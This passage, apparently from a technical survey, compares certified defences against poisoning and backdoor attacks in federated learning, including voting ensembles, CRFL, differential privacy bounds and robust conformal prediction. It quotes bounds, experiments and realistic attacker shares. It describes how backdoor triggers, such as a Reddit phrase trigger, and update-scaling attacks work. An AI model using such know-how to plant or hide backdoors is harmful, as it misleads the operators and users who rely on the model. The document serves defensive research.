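where the minimum and maximum are over all labels. Suppose the attacker wants a triggered 7 to come out as 0, and the defence changes the scores of 0, 1 and 7 by −2, +0.5 and +1. The loss for the attacker's label then rises by something between 0 and 3, and a higher loss means a weaker backdoor.

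By the second theorem, the lower bound summed over the triggered images is not negative if the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one by at most a certain amount at every pixel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack's success rate must fall. But the bound can never be positive for any image, because the smallest change is at most v_y. So the condition can hold only if the bound is zero for every triggered image, which means that no label loses more score than the attacker's. The backdoor therefore cannot work better with the defence than without it, but the theorem does not show that it works any worse.

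An honest client also cannot check whether the condition holds, because the permitted difference depends on the real trigger. The analysis covers only fixed patches. Zhang and colleagues leave triggers that vary between images, such as reflections, to future work.

Zhang and colleagues bound the loss summed over many images, which does not guarantee the prediction for any one of them. They argue that one should certify the behaviour of training rather than of predictions because poisoning happens during training, but users act on predictions.

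FLIP did well in experiments. In the theorem's setting, with the attacker active in every round, the backdoor's success rate fell from 64% to 5%. In larger tests with neural networks and 100 clients, where four of the ten clients in each round were malicious, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 23%, while accuracy dropped from 78% to 71%. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, Krum cut the success rate on MNIST to 0.14%, with better accuracy than FLIP, although they write that all existing defences fail against this attack. On CIFAR-10, Krum held the success rate to 19% but reduced accuracy to 40%.

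### Votes on graphs and actions

The counting argument behind FLCert needs only a fixed number of voters and a limit on how many the attacker can affect, so it applies to other kinds of input and output, including graphs, which are networks of nodes and links such as molecules. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) deals with backdoors that several clients plant together in a graph model. The trigger is typically a small pattern of nodes and links that the attacker attaches to a test graph.

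Counting votes can directly limit the effect of such a trigger. Suppose the server hashes each link of a test graph into one of 30 parts, using only the identities of the two nodes it joins, and has the same model classify every part. If 25 parts vote for one label and 5 for another, a trigger that adds or removes up to nine links cannot change the result, because it changes at most nine votes. This holds even if the model contains a backdoor, because the comparison is between two inputs to the same model. For the same reason, the guarantee does not ensure that a poisoned model labels the clean graph correctly. FLCert's certificate compares two training runs on the same input, so it covers the poisoned training in a backdoor attack, while the graph guarantee covers the trigger. The graph guarantee fails if the trigger changes a node's features, since one node can appear in many parts.

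In federated reinforcement learning, the clients are agents that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and they share updates to a common policy. An early scheme, *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021), filters out suspicious gradients. It guarantees that training converges, but not that the trained policy will choose a particular action in a given situation. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also addresses robustness in this setting, as does *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) for methods that estimate the value of each action.

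A server could train N policies on separate groups of agents, as Cao and colleagues do with classifiers, and have them vote on the action in each situation. If the actions are discrete, the vote counts give a certified security level for each choice. A single changed action can lead an agent into situations it would not otherwise have met, so the level for a whole run is the lowest level of any choice in it. If 199 choices could each withstand 40 malicious agents and one could withstand only three, the run is certified against three.

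A vote makes little sense for numeric actions such as a steering angle, so the server can take the median instead. With 11 policies, the median is the sixth-smallest value. If an attacker controls two policies, the median still lies between the fourth and eighth of the original values. If those are 1 and 5 degrees, the attacker can choose any angle in between. The guarantee is then a range, and whether it is narrow enough depends on the task.

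### Prediction sets

A model can also return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. *Conformal prediction* does this with held-out calibration examples. Each example gets a score, such as one minus the model's confidence in the correct label, and the threshold is chosen so that 90% of the scores are at or below it. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, about 90% of the sets contain the right label however good or bad the model is, though a bad model produces larger sets.

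In the federated version, the clients report statistics about their scores, and a malicious client can report anything. Suppose there are ten clients with equally many examples, and two are malicious. If those two report only zeros, the threshold falls to a value that covers 87.5% of the honest scores, so the sets miss the right label more often than the guarantee allows. If they report only ones, the threshold rises to the maximum and every set contains every label, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the sets useless.

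Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, allow malicious clients to report arbitrary statistics. They prove a bound on the share of prediction sets that contain the right label and show that this share is asymptotically close to the chosen level. They also report that their method, Rob-FCP, remained robust against several attacks on five datasets, some from healthcare. Two later papers continue this work. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) aims to reduce how much clients have to send, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies conformal prediction to systems that retrieve documents before they answer.

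Coverage of this kind is an average over ordinary inputs, so an attack may completely change the set for one input as long as enough other sets still contain the right label. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration examples, and an attacker who stamps a trigger on test images breaks that assumption. A model with a backdoor could then leave the right label out of every triggered image's set, while the sets for ordinary images still contained it 90% of the time.

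### The guarantees side by side

The last column of the table shows whether the theorem fixes the output for one given input.

| Scheme | What the attacker may do | What the theorem bounds | Single prediction fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among groups, Cao and colleagues | Anything, with up to m clients | Number of votes that change | Yes |
| *CRFL* | Alter training data by a limited amount and scale up updates, in one round | Distance between models, then the vote among noisy copies | Yes, if the loss is convex |
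| User-level differential privacy | Send any updates, which the server clips | Change in the distribution of trained models | Only the average over training runs |
| SparseFed, Panda and colleagues | Send any updates in every round, which the server clips | Distance between the final models | No |
| FL-WBC, Sun and colleagues | Plant any effect, then stop | Least distance that the effect moves afterwards | No |
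| LeadFL, Zhu and colleagues | Plant backdoors or targeted errors, also in bursts | Certified radius for the model | No |
| FLIP, Zhang and colleagues | Plant a fixed patch trigger, as one of two clients | Change in loss on triggered and clean images | No |
| Vote among parts of a graph | Add or remove a limited number of links in the test graph | Number of votes that change | Yes, relative to the same model |
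| Vote among policies | Anything, with up to m agents | Number of votes that change in each situation | Yes for separate actions, a range for numerical ones |
| Rob-FCP, Kang and colleagues | Report any calibration statistics | Share of sets that contain the right label | No |

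## How many malicious clients do the certificates tolerate in experiments?

Of the schemes described so far, only voting and user-level differential privacy certify a label against clients that send arbitrary updates, so this section gives client counts only for these two. Researchers can measure certified accuracy without running an attack. They train the models on honest clients, record the votes or confidences for each test input, and use these to compute the certified security level m*.

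### Handwritten digits with 1,000 clients

The main result is for FLCert-D, which puts clients into disjoint groups. Cao and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST among 1,000 clients and hashed the clients into 500 groups, so an average group had two clients and about 120 images. When the digits were spread evenly over the clients, certified accuracy was 81% with 100 malicious clients. On those 81% of test images, the correct label led the runner-up by at least 200 of the 500 votes, for example by 350 to 150.

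Certified accuracy fell to at most 74% when the data were non-IID. To create such data, the experimenters divided the clients into ten sets, one per digit. Each training image went to a client in its own digit's set with probability q, and otherwise to a client in one of the other nine sets. With q = 0.5, about half of a client's images showed the same digit. If both clients in a group came from the set for threes, their model was trained on about 60 threes and only six or seven images of each other digit.

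The 2021 version of the method used random groups of ten clients, so each of its 500 models was trained on about 600 images. Cao and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 88% with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. With q = 0.9, where nine in ten of a client's images show the same digit, certified accuracy was 83% with ten malicious clients. With these larger groups, the formula certifies nothing beyond 60 malicious clients, so they cannot match the later result at 100.

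In the 2021 tests, increasing the number of sampled models from 100 to 500 raised certified accuracy significantly, but increasing it to 1,000 added little. This is because, under the formula with groups of ten clients, a unanimous vote can certify a prediction against at most 42 malicious clients if the server samples 100 models, 60 if it samples 500 and 63 if it samples 1,000. Training a model on every possible group would raise the limit only to 66.

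The 2022 experiments also compared FLCert-D, which uses disjoint groups of clients, with FLCert-P, which uses random groups of the same average size. FLCert-D had higher certified accuracy when few clients were malicious, and FLCert-P did when many were. To certify an MNIST image against 100 malicious clients, FLCert-D needs at most 351 of the 500 votes, while FLCert-P needs about 398 because it must allow for sampling error. Against 250, FLCert-D needs all 500 votes, while FLCert-P needs only 494 because its formula accounts for some malicious clients sharing a group.

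### More groups or better models

In FLCert, Cao and colleagues use N groups of n/N clients on average, so a larger N means smaller groups. They found that increasing N lowers accuracy without an attack but lets FLCert tolerate more malicious clients. With N = 200 on MNIST, each model would learn from 300 images instead of 120. But 100 malicious clients could then reverse any vote that was not unanimous, so a certified accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients would require unanimous votes on 81% of the test images.

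This trade-off also limits results on other tasks. On the activity data, the model distinguishes six activities, such as walking and standing. For next-word prediction, each client is a Reddit user with 247 posts on average. The last column gives the highest level that FLCert-D can certify with the chosen number of groups, even if every model votes for the right label.

| Task | Clients n | Groups N | Clients per group | Highest possible m* |
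|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 250 (25% of clients) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 (10%) |
| Activity recognition | 30 | 15 | 2 | 7 (23%) |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 250 (0.3%) |

The Reddit experiment has by far the most clients, but its limit on malicious clients is the lowest as a percentage of the total. An attacker who controlled 1% of the users would have 800 clients, more than three times the maximum that a vote among 500 models can withstand.

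Hashing may have lowered the limit on MNIST further, since it leaves about 68 of the 500 groups empty. If the untrained models of these groups were counted in the vote, they would all predict the same label for a given image, because every group uses the same random seed. Whenever that label was wrong, the correct label would have at most 432 votes against 68, and m* could not exceed 182.

### Why FLCert-P certified no one on CIFAR-10

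FLCert-P could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client on CIFAR-10 or the activity data because it used too few models.

Suppose all 20 models on CIFAR-10 vote for the same label. If the true share of models that vote for this label is p, a unanimous sample occurs with probability p²⁰. As on MNIST, α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images leave each image an error probability of one in ten million, which gives the lower bound on p:

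p²⁰ = 0.0000001, so p ≈ 0.447

This is below one half, so the scheme abstains on every image, including those on which all the models agree. Certified accuracy is therefore zero even without malicious clients, although the 20 votes may well identify the right label.

With 24 models, a unanimous vote would just pass one half, but certifying an image against one malicious client would take 27 models. Alternatively, Cao and colleagues could have certified an image against one malicious client with 20 models by raising α to about 0.064, a 6.4% risk of at least one false certificate in the test set.

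For activity recognition, 15 models and roughly 2,600 test inputs give a lower bound of about 0.37. When Cao and colleagues increased the number of sampled pairs to 500, FLCert-P certified some inputs against eight malicious clients out of 30. No vote among pairs can certify against more than eight in this setting, and certifying against eight requires all 500 models to agree.

In the 2021 experiment, Cao and colleagues did not need to sample. They trained one model on each of the 435 possible pairs of clients and obtained certificates against the same maximum of eight malicious clients, with fewer models and no risk of sampling error.

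### The training method inside each group

The certificate treats every group with a malicious client as corrupted, so a robust aggregation rule inside the groups affects certified accuracy only by changing the quality of the models from groups that have none.

Cao and colleagues tested five base algorithms on non-IID MNIST. They used 200 groups so that each would have more than two clients, since Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are not defined for groups of two. FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean gave similar certified accuracy. Krum did worse because it keeps only one client's update and so wastes most of the group's data. FLTrust did best when few clients were malicious. Its server has 100 clean training images, which add considerably to the 300 or so in an average group.

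They also ran published attacks against both the 200-group vote and a single global model. The single model usually did as well as the vote or better when few clients were malicious, but the vote did better when many were. Both withstood the attacks when trained with FLTrust, so a robust aggregation rule can help against known attacks even when it doesn't improve the certificate.

### Backdoors and untargeted attacks

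Certified accuracy was nearly the same for backdoor attacks and for attacks meant to degrade the model overall. Both figures come from the same clean models and the same formula. The only difference is that the backdoor test uses inputs that carry the trigger.

The triggers were small. On the activity data, for example, the trigger set every twentieth sensor feature to zero, and the attacker's target label was walking upstairs. On Reddit, the trigger was the phrase "pasta from Astoria is", which the attacker wanted the model to continue with "delicious". A model trained without poisoned examples has not learned to respond to a trigger, so its vote rarely changes. The close agreement therefore confirms that these triggers have little effect on clean models, but it is not evidence that backdoors and sabotage are equally hard to carry out.

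### The comparison with FedAvg and CRFL

Cao and colleagues compared FLCert with a single FedAvg model and with CRFL. They ran CRFL with a clipping threshold of 15, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 1,000 noisy copies of the model. Without malicious clients, FedAvg and CRFL were more accurate than FLCert on all five datasets (counting the two versions of MNIST separately), because their models learn from all the clients. With one malicious client, the certified accuracy of both FedAvg and CRFL fell to zero.

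Cao and colleagues gave CRFL a zero because, they argue, a malicious client can change its data without limit. They did not get the zero by attacking CRFL and measuring its accuracy.

The comparison used neural networks, but CRFL's theorem requires a convex loss, so the comparison could not measure how well CRFL withstands the limited attack it was designed for. It also does not measure how much damage practical attacks would do to CRFL. A test on logistic regression, with a stated limit on how far the malicious clients alter their data, would be fairer to CRFL.

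FLCert's certificate would hold even in that test, because it covers anything a malicious client does, including small changes to its data. But CRFL could certify robustness to some attacks that FLCert cannot. If 600 of 1,000 clients each altered their examples very slightly, they could control a majority of FLCert's groups, and FLCert would then guarantee nothing. CRFL might still cover this attack, because its certified radius shrinks as the number of malicious clients grows but never reaches zero.

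### Clients that hold only two digits

Voting gives weaker guarantees when each client's data cover only a few labels. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested FLCert-D on 100 clients split into 20 groups of five. There were five types of client, each with images of a different pair of digits. A random group of five includes all five types only about 4% of the time. For any given digit, roughly a third of the groups have no examples, so their models can hardly vote for it.

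The remedy is to put one client of each type into every group. The server never sees the data, so it infers the types by having each client train for one pass over its data and then clustering the resulting updates by similarity. The table lists the largest number of malicious clients at which certified accuracy stayed above each threshold on MNIST, with 50 training images per client.

| Certified accuracy above | Random groups (FLCert-D) | One client of each type per group |
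|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

Without an attack, the two methods had similar accuracy, 89.7% and 90.2%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference between them. With mixed groups, at least 19 of the 20 votes were correct on more than 60% of the test images. Grouping similar clients together lowered accuracy to 26.7% even without an attack, because each model had then learned only two digits.

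Random grouping also made certified accuracy vary more between trials. At four malicious clients, its standard deviation over ten trials was around ten percentage points for FLCert-D and about one for the mixed groups. Nakada and colleagues cite the FLCert paper for this instability, but Cao and colleagues had repeated their MNIST experiment with 50 pairs of seeds and found little variation. Their results probably varied less because they used 500 models rather than 20, so lucky and unlucky groups averaged out much better, and because their clients held a wider mix of digits.

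The certified levels for mixed groups hold if the attacker takes over clients after the server has formed the groups, but not if malicious clients take part in the grouping. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can send a false first update to influence which type the server assigns it. A false update can also shift the clusters and so move honest clients into different groups. This would violate a requirement of FLCert-D's proof, that every group without a malicious client keeps its members.

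On Fashion-MNIST, mixed groups tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as random groups. But clustering can also fail without an attacker. At two of the four dataset sizes, it merged some of the types in one trial in ten and produced 25 groups instead of 20. Certified accuracy was lower in those trials, but still higher than with random grouping.

### Certificates from differential privacy

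Xie and colleagues measured how many malicious clients user-level differential privacy certifies robustness against. Their main tests use tasks with two labels: telling handwritten zeros from ones, airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and positive from negative tweets in Sent140, where each account is a client. For CIFAR-10, they started from a network trained without differential privacy on a related set of photographs.

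The experiments varied the noise and measured certified accuracy at each resulting privacy level ε. The number of certified clients peaked at a different ε for each task. The last two columns of the table give limits on this number, calculated from the paper's theorem at the peak ε. The first limit assumes that the trained models are, on average, fully confident in the right label. The second also subtracts the margin needed for 99% statistical confidence when the server estimates this average from 1,000 trained models.

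| Task | Clients n | Clients per round | ε at the peak | Limit on m | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 200 | 20 | 0.63 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or bird | 200 | 40 | 0.15 | 13 | 9 |
| Sent140, positive or negative | 805 | 10 | 0.22 | 27 | 6 |

On MNIST, the measured number of malicious clients tolerated peaked at about four out of 200, at ε = 0.63, which is as many as the theorem allows at that ε. The model was still 97% accurate, so the privacy guarantee limited the certificate, not the model's confidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Xie and colleagues give a maximum of about five at an ε near 0.4, which the theorem allows but which does not quite fit a peak at 0.63.

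These counts treat the average over 1,000 trained models as exact. Including the margin of error for 99% confidence lowers the counts on all the tasks, and on MNIST at ε = 0.63 the count cannot exceed two. For CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues also report a maximum of four malicious clients at 80% confidence, based on about 70 trained models.

The best ε also depends on how many malicious clients the operator wants to withstand. On CIFAR-10, the certificates tolerated the most malicious clients at ε = 0.15, but certified accuracy against two malicious clients was highest at ε = 0.24. An operator who expects only two attackers can therefore add less noise and certify more inputs.

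The largest certified number of malicious clients also fell when Xie and colleagues made the data more non-IID by splitting MNIST and CIFAR-10 less evenly among the clients. The best ε for MNIST was 0.62 with an even split, 0.28 with a moderately uneven one and 0.41 with a very uneven one, so there is no simple rule for adjusting the noise.

Even at the same ε, the number of malicious clients tolerated also depended on the clipping method. On MNIST, a fixed limit on the length of the whole update gave the highest number. On the other two tasks, setting the limit at the median length of the clients' updates worked better. The median itself reveals a little about the clients, and Xie and colleagues concede that this makes both the privacy guarantee and the certificate slightly inexact.

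Xie and colleagues also tested instance-level privacy, which counts poisoned examples instead of clients, on a system with ten clients. On MNIST, it certified robustness to at most about 12 poisoned examples. At a similar ε, user-level privacy certified robustness to about five malicious clients, who they say hold roughly 1,250 examples. That figure looks too high for the two-digit task. MNIST has about 12,700 training images of zeros and ones, so five of 200 clients would hold about 320 in total. Even with 320 examples, the user-level guarantee covers far more poisoned data than the instance-level one.

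### The counts and what they guarantee

The results of four malicious clients under differential privacy and 100 under FLCert-D are not directly comparable, because both the guarantees and the tasks differ. The table therefore gives the terms of each guarantee beside its result. "Some inputs" means that certified accuracy was above zero at that number of malicious clients.

| Scheme and task | Result | Terms of the guarantee |
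|---|---|---|
| FLCert-D, MNIST, IID | 81% at 100 of 1,000 clients | Arbitrary updates; certain, for the models actually trained |
| FLCert-D, MNIST, non-IID | 74% at 100 of 1,000 | Same |
| Random groups of ten, MNIST | 88% at 20 of 1,000 | Arbitrary updates; 0.1% risk of any false certificate in the test set |
| All 435 pairs, activity data | Some inputs at 8 of 30 | Arbitrary updates; certain |
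| 500 sampled pairs, activity data | Some inputs at 8 of 30 | Arbitrary updates; 0.1% risk of any false certificate |
| FLCert-P, CIFAR-10, 20 models | None | Abstains on every input |
| FLCert-D, MNIST, two digits per client | Over 80% at 2 of 100 | Arbitrary updates; certain, but the level varies with the grouping |
| Mixed groups, same data | Over 80% at 5 of 100 | Arbitrary updates, but only from clients that were honest during grouping |
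| CRFL, all five datasets | 0% at 1 client | Arbitrary updates, which its theorem does not cover |
| User-level privacy, MNIST, two labels | Some inputs at about 4 of 200 | Arbitrary updates; average over training runs, no allowance for estimation error |
| User-level privacy, CIFAR-10, two labels | Some inputs at 4 of 200 | Arbitrary updates; average over training runs, 80% confidence |
| Instance-level privacy, MNIST, two labels | Some inputs at about 12 poisoned examples | Altered data only; average over training runs |

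## How loose are the bounds at realistic scale?

A scheme may withstand more malicious clients than its proof certifies, in which case a tighter proof would raise the certified number. That number may also be smaller than the number of attackers a real deployment would face. If the bound is already exact, the remedy is a different scheme or some way of keeping attackers out.

### What a corrupted group can do

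In the earlier vote of 420 to 50 among 500 models, FLCert-D certifies label y against 185 malicious clients. That number is for the worst case, in which each malicious client changes a different group's vote from y to the runner-up z.

An attacker who infects phones at random cannot choose which groups they land in, so some of its clients share a group and others land in groups that had not voted for y. If the attacker corrupts a share f of the groups and makes them all vote for z, then y keeps 420(1 − f) votes and z has 50(1 − f) + 500f. The two tie at f = 0.425, or about 213 groups, and reaching that many groups takes about 277 randomly placed clients on average. Against such an attacker, the certified number is about a third too low.

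Whether every corrupted group switches its vote depends on the training method inside the group. With FedAvg, every corrupted group can switch, because one malicious client can replace its group's model with any other, including one that returns the clean models' second choice. The certificate is therefore nearly exact for an attacker who can choose which clients to compromise. This fits the tightness theorem, under which no larger number of malicious clients can be certified without assumptions about training. Assuming FedAvg would not raise that number, because FedAvg does not restrict the attacker. Assuming a robust rule inside each group, such as the median, might raise it.

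Published attacks fall well short of the worst case. In their tests of FLCert with FedAvg, Cao and colleagues used an attack that forces a group's combined update to zero, so the group's model stays untrained. The attack does not direct that model's vote to the runner-up label, as a worst-case attack would. If each group had its own random seed, the untrained models would scatter their votes roughly evenly over the ten digits, and a label that began with 84% of the votes would probably stay ahead even with nine in ten groups corrupted. These experiments used one seed for all groups, so the untrained models all vote for the same label on a given image. That makes the attack stronger on most images but harmless where that label is correct. High accuracy under this attack is therefore weak evidence that the certificate is loose.

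There is better reason to think the bounds are loose when groups are large, because the server trains on only a few members at a time. In the Reddit experiment, it picked 2.5% of a group in each of 1,000 rounds. A malicious client would take part in about 25 rounds, and its last would come about 40 rounds before the end on average. Honest training in those final rounds may well undo much of the damage, but the certificate still counts the group as corrupted.

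### A zero certificate and a working model

The gap is widest for a single FedAvg model, whose certified security level is zero. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) attacked such models to lower their overall accuracy, in systems where the server picks 25 to 50 clients per round out of thousands. The table gives the accuracy of plain averaging at the largest shares of malicious clients that they consider realistic. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

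| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(With 1,000 clients, the smallest system they tested, 0.01% is a tenth of a client. Such a figure presumably reflects how rarely a malicious client takes part, not a head count.)

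Shejwalkar and colleagues write that these results contradict earlier claims that averaging cannot converge with even one malicious client. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the server rarely picks an attacker. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious client can force any result in a round in which the server picks it. But with 50 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients malicious, only about one round in 20 includes an attacker, and at 0.01% only about one in 200. Training in the honest rounds in between repairs the model. The certified level is still zero, because the server could pick an attacker in the last round, with no later rounds to repair the model.

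The certified schemes also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In a comparison of aggregation methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging, 74.2% for the 2021 voting ensemble and 64.1% for CRFL. Plain averaging still reaches 82.9% under attack, well above both certified schemes. For an operator who is concerned only with sabotage and accepts the assumed shares of malicious clients, either scheme would therefore reduce accuracy more than the attack would.

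The study leaves out backdoors. In the next-word experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight malicious clients out of 80,000 (0.01%) were enough for a backdoor to work half the time, whereas attacks on overall accuracy lower it by a few points at that share. Against the same eight attackers, a vote among 500 groups of the 80,000 clients would certify any prediction with a lead of at least 17 votes.

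More recent measurements also suggest a gap between proofs and practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran published attacks on image, text and tabular data with FedAvg and no defence. They picked participants at random and gave clients uneven data, computing power and connections. Several attacks that look reliable in idealised tests lost their effect or visibly harmed the main task. Attack success also varied sharply from round to round, so they averaged it over the last tenth of training instead of reporting the final round.

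They do exclude one effective technique, scaling up updates, arguing that it damages ordinary accuracy and gives the attack away. Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled by a factor of 100 and saw no such loss of accuracy, so the restriction probably makes the attacks look weaker than they are. Unlike FLCert's certificate, a measured success rate depends on such choices by the experimenter.

### How many attackers should a deployment expect?

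Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, which have about a thousand to ten billion clients such as phones, from cross-silo systems, which have 2 to 100 clients such as banks or hospitals. For cross-device systems, they estimate that realistically at most 0.1% of clients are malicious if the attacker can only alter data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker crafts updates, which requires breaking into the devices. Earlier work on such attacks and defences typically assumed 20% to 50%, in systems of 50 to 100 clients.

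They argue that controlling a large share of clients would not be worth the cost. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker could buy devices at roughly $25 each and modify them, rent a botnet, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with a training program that changes often. Anyone able to do this could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach a tenth of the clients could probably control the server too, which no client-side defence addresses.

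This is a reasonable judgement rather than a measurement, since the ranges come from surveys and discussions among specialists. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they know such systems directly but also have a stake in the answer. The authors assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, which are the cheapest way to gain control of many clients. Even a share as small as 0.01% would mean 100,000 malicious phones out of a billion.

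Later papers have not agreed on lower or higher figures. Chen and colleagues call 1% to 10% practical, which is ten to a thousand times the earlier figures, but they simulate 100 clients, so the smallest attack they can test is 1%. Mouri and colleagues accept that coordinating 200,000 phones is impractical and that fake clients may fail verification, but they argue that malware still makes large attacks possible. It could spread through malicious apps or compromised software updates, and each infected phone could then poison the model without contacting any other. They describe how such an attack might work on a system like Gboard and cite real malware campaigns as precedents, but do not estimate what share of phones the malware would reach.

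Operators mostly rely on attackers being rare. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities. Only three offer any defence against poisoning. The defences named are Krum and Bulyan, and neither certifies a prediction.

### Group size sets the tolerated share

For a vote, the largest tolerable share of malicious clients depends on the group size k and on little else. Take the best case, in which all models agree. With disjoint groups there are N = n/k models, and m* is at most N/2. Dividing by n gives the share:

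m*/n ≤ 1/(2k)

With random groups, the lead is p_y − p_z = 1, and the condition for FLCert-P becomes

C(n−m, k)/C(n, k) > 1/2

The left-hand side is the probability that a random group has no malicious member. When n is much larger than k, it is close to (1 − m/n)^k. Taking the k-th root and rearranging gives

m/n < 1 − 2^(−1/k)

| Clients per group, k | Disjoint groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
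| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.69% |
| 500 | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| 5,000 | 0.010% | 0.014% |

For large k, the advantage of random groups settles at about 39%. The random-group column uses the exact vote shares, so a server that estimates them from a sample gets a somewhat smaller advantage.

The total number of clients appears in neither formula. If it takes the data from 500 phones to train a useful keyboard model, a vote can tolerate at most about one malicious phone in a thousand, whether the service has a million users or a billion. The FLCert experiment on digits tolerated 10% only because two clients with 60 images each were enough to train a reasonably accurate classifier.

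In small federations of organisations, the certificate can cover more attackers than the operator has reason to fear. Thirty hospitals split into 15 disjoint pairs could be certified against up to seven malicious members, if two hospitals have enough patients between them to train a good model. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks in such federations unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

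### One million clients

If 0.1% of a million clients are malicious, there are 1,000 attackers. The 500 disjoint groups used for the digits can certify against at most 250 attackers, so they guarantee nothing here, even if the vote is unanimous. The server needs at least 2,000 groups to certify a prediction against 1,000 attackers, and with exactly 2,000, every model must agree on that prediction.

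| Disjoint groups | Clients per group | Most attackers certifiable | A vote that withstands 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 250 | None |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 0 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 2,500 | 3,500 to 1,500 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 11,000 to 9,000 |

(The votes assume that ties go to the winning label.)

If only 0.01% of the clients are malicious, there are 100 attackers, and 500 groups are enough if they vote 350 to 150. The same margin certified 81% of the digit images against 100 attackers in a system a thousand times smaller. Whether the certificate is useful at this scale therefore depends on which of the two attacker shares is right.

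Random groups avoid the need for thousands of models. Suppose the server draws 500 random groups of 500 clients each. With the same allowance for sampling error as in the digit experiments, a unanimous vote is certified against about 1,260 malicious clients, compared with 250 for 500 disjoint groups. A label needs about 480 of the 500 votes to withstand the 1,000 attackers. The bound is higher because the random groups have only 250,000 places in total, so at least three quarters of the clients never take part, and the malicious ones among them do no harm. In a population of a billion, 500 random groups of the same size would tolerate the same share of malicious clients, while disjoint groups of 500 would require two million models.

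But the server must keep its sample secret, because an attacker who knew it could overturn the vote by compromising a few hundred well-chosen phones. The scheme also discards most of the data that made federated learning attractive, although this reduces accuracy only if 500 clients are too few to train a good model.

By the same arithmetic, the Reddit experiment's limit of 0.3% looks less restrictive than it first did. At the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, 8 or 80 of the experiment's 80,000 clients would be attackers, and 500 groups can certify robustness against up to 250.

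### A production privacy budget in the bound

The certificates from differential privacy can use privacy budgets from a real service, Gboard. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production language model in Gboard that learns from users' data now trains with federated learning and differential privacy. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Google Research, 2024) gives the budgets for more than 30 such models, with user-level ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

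The table substitutes these values directly into the formula for K from Xie and colleagues. It uses the average confidences from the earlier example, 0.9 for the leading label and 0.05 for the runner-up, and the ideal case in which every possible training run yields full confidence in the same label.

| ε | Clients certified at 0.9 and 0.05 | Clients certified at full confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.994 | 1 | 11 |
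| 13.69 | 0 | 1 |

Google's strongest budget in that list, ε = 0.994, certifies robustness against one malicious phone, but only if the leading word has more than e^(2ε) = 7.3 times the average confidence of the runner-up. A keyboard model often splits its confidence among several plausible next words, with values such as 0.3 and 0.1, and then the certificate doesn't cover even one malicious phone. If the budget covers only a phone joining or leaving, a takeover counts as two changes and the required ratio rises to 53. At ε = 13.69, certifying robustness against one malicious phone would require a runner-up with an average confidence of about one in a trillion.

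Certifying the earlier confidences against 1,000 attackers would require ε below 0.0015. Google Research treats ε = 10 as reasonable for privacy and ε = 1 as strong, and neither value is meant to resist many attackers. A large population makes a small ε easier to achieve, because the server averages the noise over more clients, but an operator concerned only with privacy has no reason to choose an ε nearly 700 times smaller than the strong value.

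Google has since changed the system. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that Gboard models now train faster, with better accuracy and smaller privacy budgets. Phones used to compute updates whenever they were available, and the operator could only limit how often each one contributed. Now phones upload encrypted training data in advance, so the server can schedule every device to take part equally often, with its turns as far apart as possible. This improves the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. Lowering ε this way also improves the certificate without making the model less confident.

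Daly and colleagues calculate their budgets with *zero-concentrated differential privacy*. Its parameter ρ limits the KL divergence between the distributions of trained models when one client changes, and the limit grows to m²ρ when m clients change. With average confidences of 0.9 and 0.05, the formula that CRFL uses for vote shares gives 0.746 as the smallest divergence that can produce a tie, so the certificate holds while m²ρ is below that value. The private Gboard models that Google described in 2023 had ρ between 0.2 and 2, which again certifies one malicious client at best. Certifying ten would require ρ below 0.0075.

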